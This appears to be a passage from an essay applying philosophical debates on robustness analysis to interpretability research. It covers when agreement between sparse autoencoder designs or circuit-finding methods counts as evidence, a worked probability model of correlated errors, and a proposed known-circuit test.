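Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober criticised Levins's strategy in 1993. Levins (1993), in *A Response to Orzack and Sober*, summarises their argument as three cases. If we know one of the models is true and all of them imply a result, the result must be true. If we know every model is false, their agreement doesn't make the result true. If we don't know whether any of them is true, their agreement proves nothing. According to Michael Weisberg's 2006 defence of the practice, *Robustness Analysis*, Orzack and Sober regarded it as a "nonempirical form of confirmation" that works only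 in unusual circumstances.

Levins replied that this misses the purpose of comparing models. Each model combines a shared core with its own simplifications. If the core leads to the same result under every plausible set of simplifications, the result follows from the core. Biologists still need observations to decide whether the core is true.

If four SAE designs find the same feature, the finding probably doesn't depend on how any one design limits the number of active latents. But all four assume that activations are sums of a few directions, so their agreement is little evidence for that assumption.

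Stegenga (2009), in *Robustness, Discordance, and Relevance*, raises more practical difficulties. Scientists may have only one suitable technique, and when they have several, they often can't tell whether the techniques are independent, partly because they tend to calibrate new techniques against old ones. Interpretability also has this problem. EAP is designed to approximate exact edge patching, so agreement between the two mainly shows that the approximation worked.

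Stegenga's chief objection is that different kinds of evidence usually conflict. In Stegenga's example, doctors' experience suggested that influenza spreads only through close contact, while mathematical models and some experiments suggested that it could also travel through the air. Advice to look for agreement doesn't help anyone decide what to believe in such a case. *Robust and Discordant Evidence* (2022) replies that robustness is still a useful aim of research, even when scientists have not yet achieved it.

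Agreement can also come from a shared mistake. In the 1950s and 1960s biologists thought they had discovered a new structure in bacteria, the mesosome. They saw it with both light and electron microscopes, and in cells preserved with several techniques. Most biologists now think preparing the samples created it. Stegenga and Menon explain that the apparently varied evidence relied on a shared preparation technique, and that new ways of preserving bacteria helped expose the error.

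A conclusion can be true even when all the evidence for it shares a weakness. In 1944 Oswald Avery and colleagues used six kinds of evidence to argue that DNA could transform one type of bacterium into another. Critics reasonably objected that all six relied on the same purification method, which might have left some protein in the DNA. The conclusion still turned out to be right.

Robert Hudson goes further in *Seeing Things* (2014), arguing that scientists don't give much weight to convergence and that even Perrin didn't really rely on it. In Hudson's view, scientists draw conclusions from the most reliable method available. When the evidence leaves several hypotheses open, they use what he calls targeted testing, looking for independent evidence about which method to trust. Stegenga reviewed the book critically for *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*.

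Stegenga criticises robustness but thinks Hudson dismisses too much evidence. Few fields have one excellent method and nothing else worth considering. If one small randomised trial found that a drug lowered the risk of death, but ten large studies using a less reliable method found that it raised the risk, doctors should not ignore the larger studies. Interpretability doesn't have a single best method either. On InterpBench, whether ACDC or EAP-IG came first depended on how researchers calculated the score.

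Hudson's advice also requires scientists to know which method is most reliable. In interpretability, known-answer tests are the most direct way to find out.

### How much a second method is worth

The value of agreement depends on how often each method is wrong and how often the methods are wrong together. Suppose a researcher uses two methods to test the claim that a component belongs to a circuit. Each method supports the claim with probability *t* = 0.8 if it is true and *f* = 0.2 if it is false. Support from one method multiplies the odds that the claim is true by *t*/*f* = 4.

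Stegenga and Menon show that these multipliers can themselves be multiplied if the methods' results are independent both when the claim is true and when it is false. Two endorsements then multiply the odds by 4 × 4 = 16. If the methods tend to make the same errors, the multiplier is

[*t*² + *ρt*(1 − *t*)] / [*f*² + *ρf*(1 − *f*)]

*ρ* is the correlation between the two methods' errors. The formula assumes this correlation is the same for true and false claims. The top line is the probability that both methods endorse a true claim, and the bottom line is the probability that both endorse a false one. In each line, the first term is the probability if the methods were independent, and the second is the extra agreement due to correlation.

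Suppose the claim had a 10% chance of being true beforehand, or odds of 1 to 9. If the methods' errors are independent, support from two methods raises the odds to 16 to 9, a probability of 16/25 = 64%. The table shows how correlated errors reduce this probability.

| Error correlation | Both endorse a true claim | Both endorse a false claim | Odds multiplied by | Probability after agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
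| 0 | 64% | 4% | 16 | 64% |
| 0.1 | 65.6% | 5.6% | 11.7 | 57% |
| 0.25 | 68% | 8% | 8.5 | 49% |
| 0.5 | 72% | 12% | 6 | 40% |
| 1 | 80% | 20% | 4 | 31% |

In the last row, the second method always repeats the first, so the result is the same as for one method. Even a fairly weak correlation of 0.25 cuts the multiplier almost in half.

The first row also shows why Wimsatt's formula should be used with care. A false claim passes both methods only 4% of the time, but 36% of the claims that pass both are false, because most of the claims tested were false.

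If the methods' errors have a correlation of 0.5 on false claims but are independent on true ones, the multiplier falls to 0.64/0.12 = 5.3. If the same correlation applies only to true claims, so that the methods tend to miss the same ones, the multiplier rises slightly, to 0.72/0.04 = 18. Whether two methods are different enough therefore depends mainly on whether they endorse the same false claims.

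Disagreement is less informative in this example. The chance that one method supports a claim and the other contradicts it is the same whether the claim is true or false. The probability that the claim is true therefore stays at 10%, and the researcher learns only that one method is wrong.

In unusual cases, two pieces of evidence that each support a claim can count against it when combined. Stegenga and Menon imagine a murder investigation in which half the suspects come from La Jolla. The murderer has blond hair and type A blood. Each trait occurs in 60% of the suspects from La Jolla and 40% of the others, so either clue alone raises the probability that the murderer is from La Jolla from 50% to 60%. But only 20% of the La Jolla suspects have both traits, compared with 40% of the others, so the two clues together lower the probability to 33%.

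Stegenga and Menon acknowledge that such examples are contrived. But something similar could happen if two weak interpretability methods usually supported different true claims but the same false ones.

#### Where the numbers come from

A researcher can count how often two methods agree about an unknown model but can't count how often they are wrong together, because that requires knowing which claims are false. On a testbed, it is a simple calculation. Suppose a set of networks with known circuits contains 1,000 components that don't belong to the circuits. Each method wrongly endorses 200 of them, and 120 are the same for both. Independent methods would share only about 40. The correlation is

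*ρ* = (0.12 − 0.2 × 0.2) / (0.2 × 0.8) = 0.5

Agreement among methods can provide evidence about the model being studied, but only known-answer tests can directly measure how strong that evidence is, so both are needed.

### Four scores that random directions almost matched

Methods can agree and still provide almost no evidence. Korznikov and colleagues showed this for four measures that researchers have taken as signs that an SAE has found a model's real features: reconstruction, automated interpretation, sparse probing, and the RAVEL fact-editing test.

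Besides their tests on artificial features, Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on the language models Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B. They compared ordinary SAEs with three restricted versions:

- **Frozen decoder:** every latent's direction stays at its random starting value. Training can change only when each latent is active and how strongly.
- **Frozen encoder:** the weights that determine what each latent responds to stay random. Training can change only the activation threshold and the directions.
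- **Soft-frozen decoder:** the directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

If the four measures showed whether training had found the right features, the ordinary SAEs should have scored far better. The table gives the main comparison.

| Measure | Ordinary SAE | Restricted SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction (share of variance explained) | 0.85 | 0.79 |
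| Automated interpretation | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Sparse probing | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| RAVEL | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The close results for reconstruction and RAVEL come from the soft-frozen version. Completely freezing the decoder or encoder had a larger effect. With 160 active latents, the share of variance explained by a JumpReLU SAE fell from 0.85 to 0.58 with a frozen decoder and 0.60 with a frozen encoder. For BatchTopK, the RAVEL score fell from 0.72–0.74 to 0.57–0.62 with a frozen decoder. Only about 30% of latents in a BatchTopK SAE with a frozen encoder scored above 0.7 on automated interpretation.

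Sparse probing was the least sensitive. With 225 active latents, a BatchTopK SAE scored 0.70 whether its directions were trained or random. Sparse probing depends only on when latents are active, which training could still change in the SAE with random directions, and this helps explain the equal scores. But even with a frozen encoder, the score was 0.65, compared with 0.50 for guessing.

The soft-frozen version is also less random than its name suggests, because its latents can move a long way towards real features. In a space with thousands of dimensions, almost every feature is nearly at right angles to a given random direction. A latent that keeps a similarity of 0.8 with its random starting direction can still reach a similarity of about 0.6 with such a feature, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. The good scores of the soft-frozen version therefore show that an SAE can do well without matching features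 closely, but not that random directions are as good as trained ones.

Korznikov and colleagues suggest that the size of the SAEs helps explain the results. The Gemma SAEs had 73,728 latents, so some were bound to track any given concept by chance. They also suspect that a trained encoder can reconstruct activations well by selecting from a large enough set of random directions, though they have not confirmed this. They present the results as a criticism of the measures, not of SAEs in general.

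The formula for two methods shows why four good scores may add so little. If a score is as likely to be good for an SAE with the wrong features as for one with the right features, *t* equals *f* and the multiplier is 1. Four such scores leave the odds unchanged even if their errors are independent. The real scores are slightly more informative than that, since ordinary SAEs did better on three of the four.

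Schupbach's account leads to the same diagnosis. A rival explanation of the good scores is that any large, flexible set of latents would do well on all four measures. Adding a second, third or fourth measure therefore does little to rule it out, but a comparison with frozen SAEs tests it directly. Korznikov and colleagues recommend this comparison for every new SAE design, and they would treat a large lead over the frozen versions as stronger evidence that a design has learned real features.

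### When methods and random seeds disagree

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna and colleagues found that popular methods for identifying which parts of an input mattered often produced conflicting results, and that practitioners had no principled way to choose between them.

Even two runs of the same method can give different results. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, report that SAEs that differed only in their random seed shared about 30% of their features. If a model had exactly as many features as each SAE has latents, two equally good SAEs with this overlap could each be right about at most 65% of the model's features, because otherwise they would have to share more than 30%. But a language model may have many more features than an SAE has latents, so both SAEs could be right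 about different features.

Finding the same feature with a second seed rules out the possibility that the latent is an accident of its starting values. It can't rule out errors that come from the training text or the design of the SAE, because both runs share those. For example, if an SAE is limited to too few active latents, training favors mixing features whatever the seed, so the same mixtures might well appear each time.

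Circuit-finding methods disagree too. EAP-IG and relevance patching are closely related, but Li and Subramani found an average rank correlation of only 0.36 between the scores the two methods gave components on the same example. The methods' circuits for the same task had an overlap of 0.23 when built from whole components and 0.16 when built from neurons.

The methods also selected different kinds of components. EAP-IG drew more on the early layers than relevance patching did. In the two Gemma models, EAP-IG's circuits consisted almost entirely of MLP layers (93.5% and 98.5%).

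Yet both methods support the conclusion that whole components recur across examples much more than individual neurons do. Li and Subramani measured how much of the circuit for a single example consisted of components that appeared in at least half of the examples of that task. The median was 88.6% for EAP-IG and 78.4% for relevance patching. For circuits made of neurons, it was only 3.9% and 4.5%. This general conclusion is robust in Levins's sense, although the particular circuits are not, because the methods disagree about which components matter.

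When one method finds the same components in its circuits for different examples, that agreement can mislead. On a Boolean logic task, the same components kept appearing, but ablating them reduced accuracy only slightly more than ablating a random set of the same size and composition. A method can keep selecting the same components because it is biased towards them, whether or not the task depends on them.

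### Testing agreement on known circuits

Researchers could use models with known circuits to test whether answers are more often right when several methods agree on them. The BlackboxNLP competition on circuit finding came close to such a test, since entries improved by combining methods. But a better combined score doesn't show how likely a claim is to be true when two particular methods both support it. A direct test could use the InterpBench models, excluding duplicate circuits, and follow five steps.

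1. Run several methods on each model, including closely related ones, such as EAP and EAP-IG, and ones that work differently, such as ACDC and information flow routes.
2. Have every method select the same number of components. InterpBench's labels are more reliable for components than for edges.
3. For each pair of methods, sort the components into those that both selected, those that only one selected, and those that neither selected. Calculate what share of each group belongs to the true circuit.
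4. Compare the components that both methods selected with an equally long list from the better method alone.
5. Calculate the correlation between the methods' errors, separately for components inside and outside the circuit.

The fourth step matters because requiring agreement shortens the list, and a single method can also improve its accuracy by returning only its most confident answers. Suppose two methods each select 100 components across all the models, and 60 of each method's selections are correct. They agree on 50 components, of which 40 are correct, so the shared list is 80% accurate, compared with 60% for each full list. But if 42 of one method's 50 most confident selections are correct, that method alone gives a more accurate list of the same length.

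The fifth step would show whether methods that work differently make different mistakes. EAP and EAP-IG both use gradients, so very small gradients might cause both to miss the same components. That would shorten the list they agree on without making it less accurate. It would be more serious if methods selected the same wrong components. Even methods with little in common could do this if, for example, they all used the same misleading pairs of inputs.

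Researchers should also treat each network, rather than each component, as one observation. Most InterpBench circuits are small, and one peculiarity of a network could cause several errors. Counting those errors separately would make the estimated correlation look more precise than it is.

The correlation might be different in a language model, so researchers would need to repeat the study on other kinds of testbed. Suppose the correlation were 0.1 on compiled transformers and 0.5 on InterpBench. With the error rates used earlier, a claim that started with a 10% chance of being true would have a 40% to 57% chance after two methods supported it. A researcher could report that range instead of assuming independence.

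The rate of agreement can be measured without knowing the true mechanism, so it can also be used to check whether testbed results may fail to apply to a language model. If two methods select mostly the same components on every testbed but mostly different ones on a language model, the language model differs from the testbeds in some way that affects at least one method. The error rates measured on the testbeds would then be a poor guide to that model.
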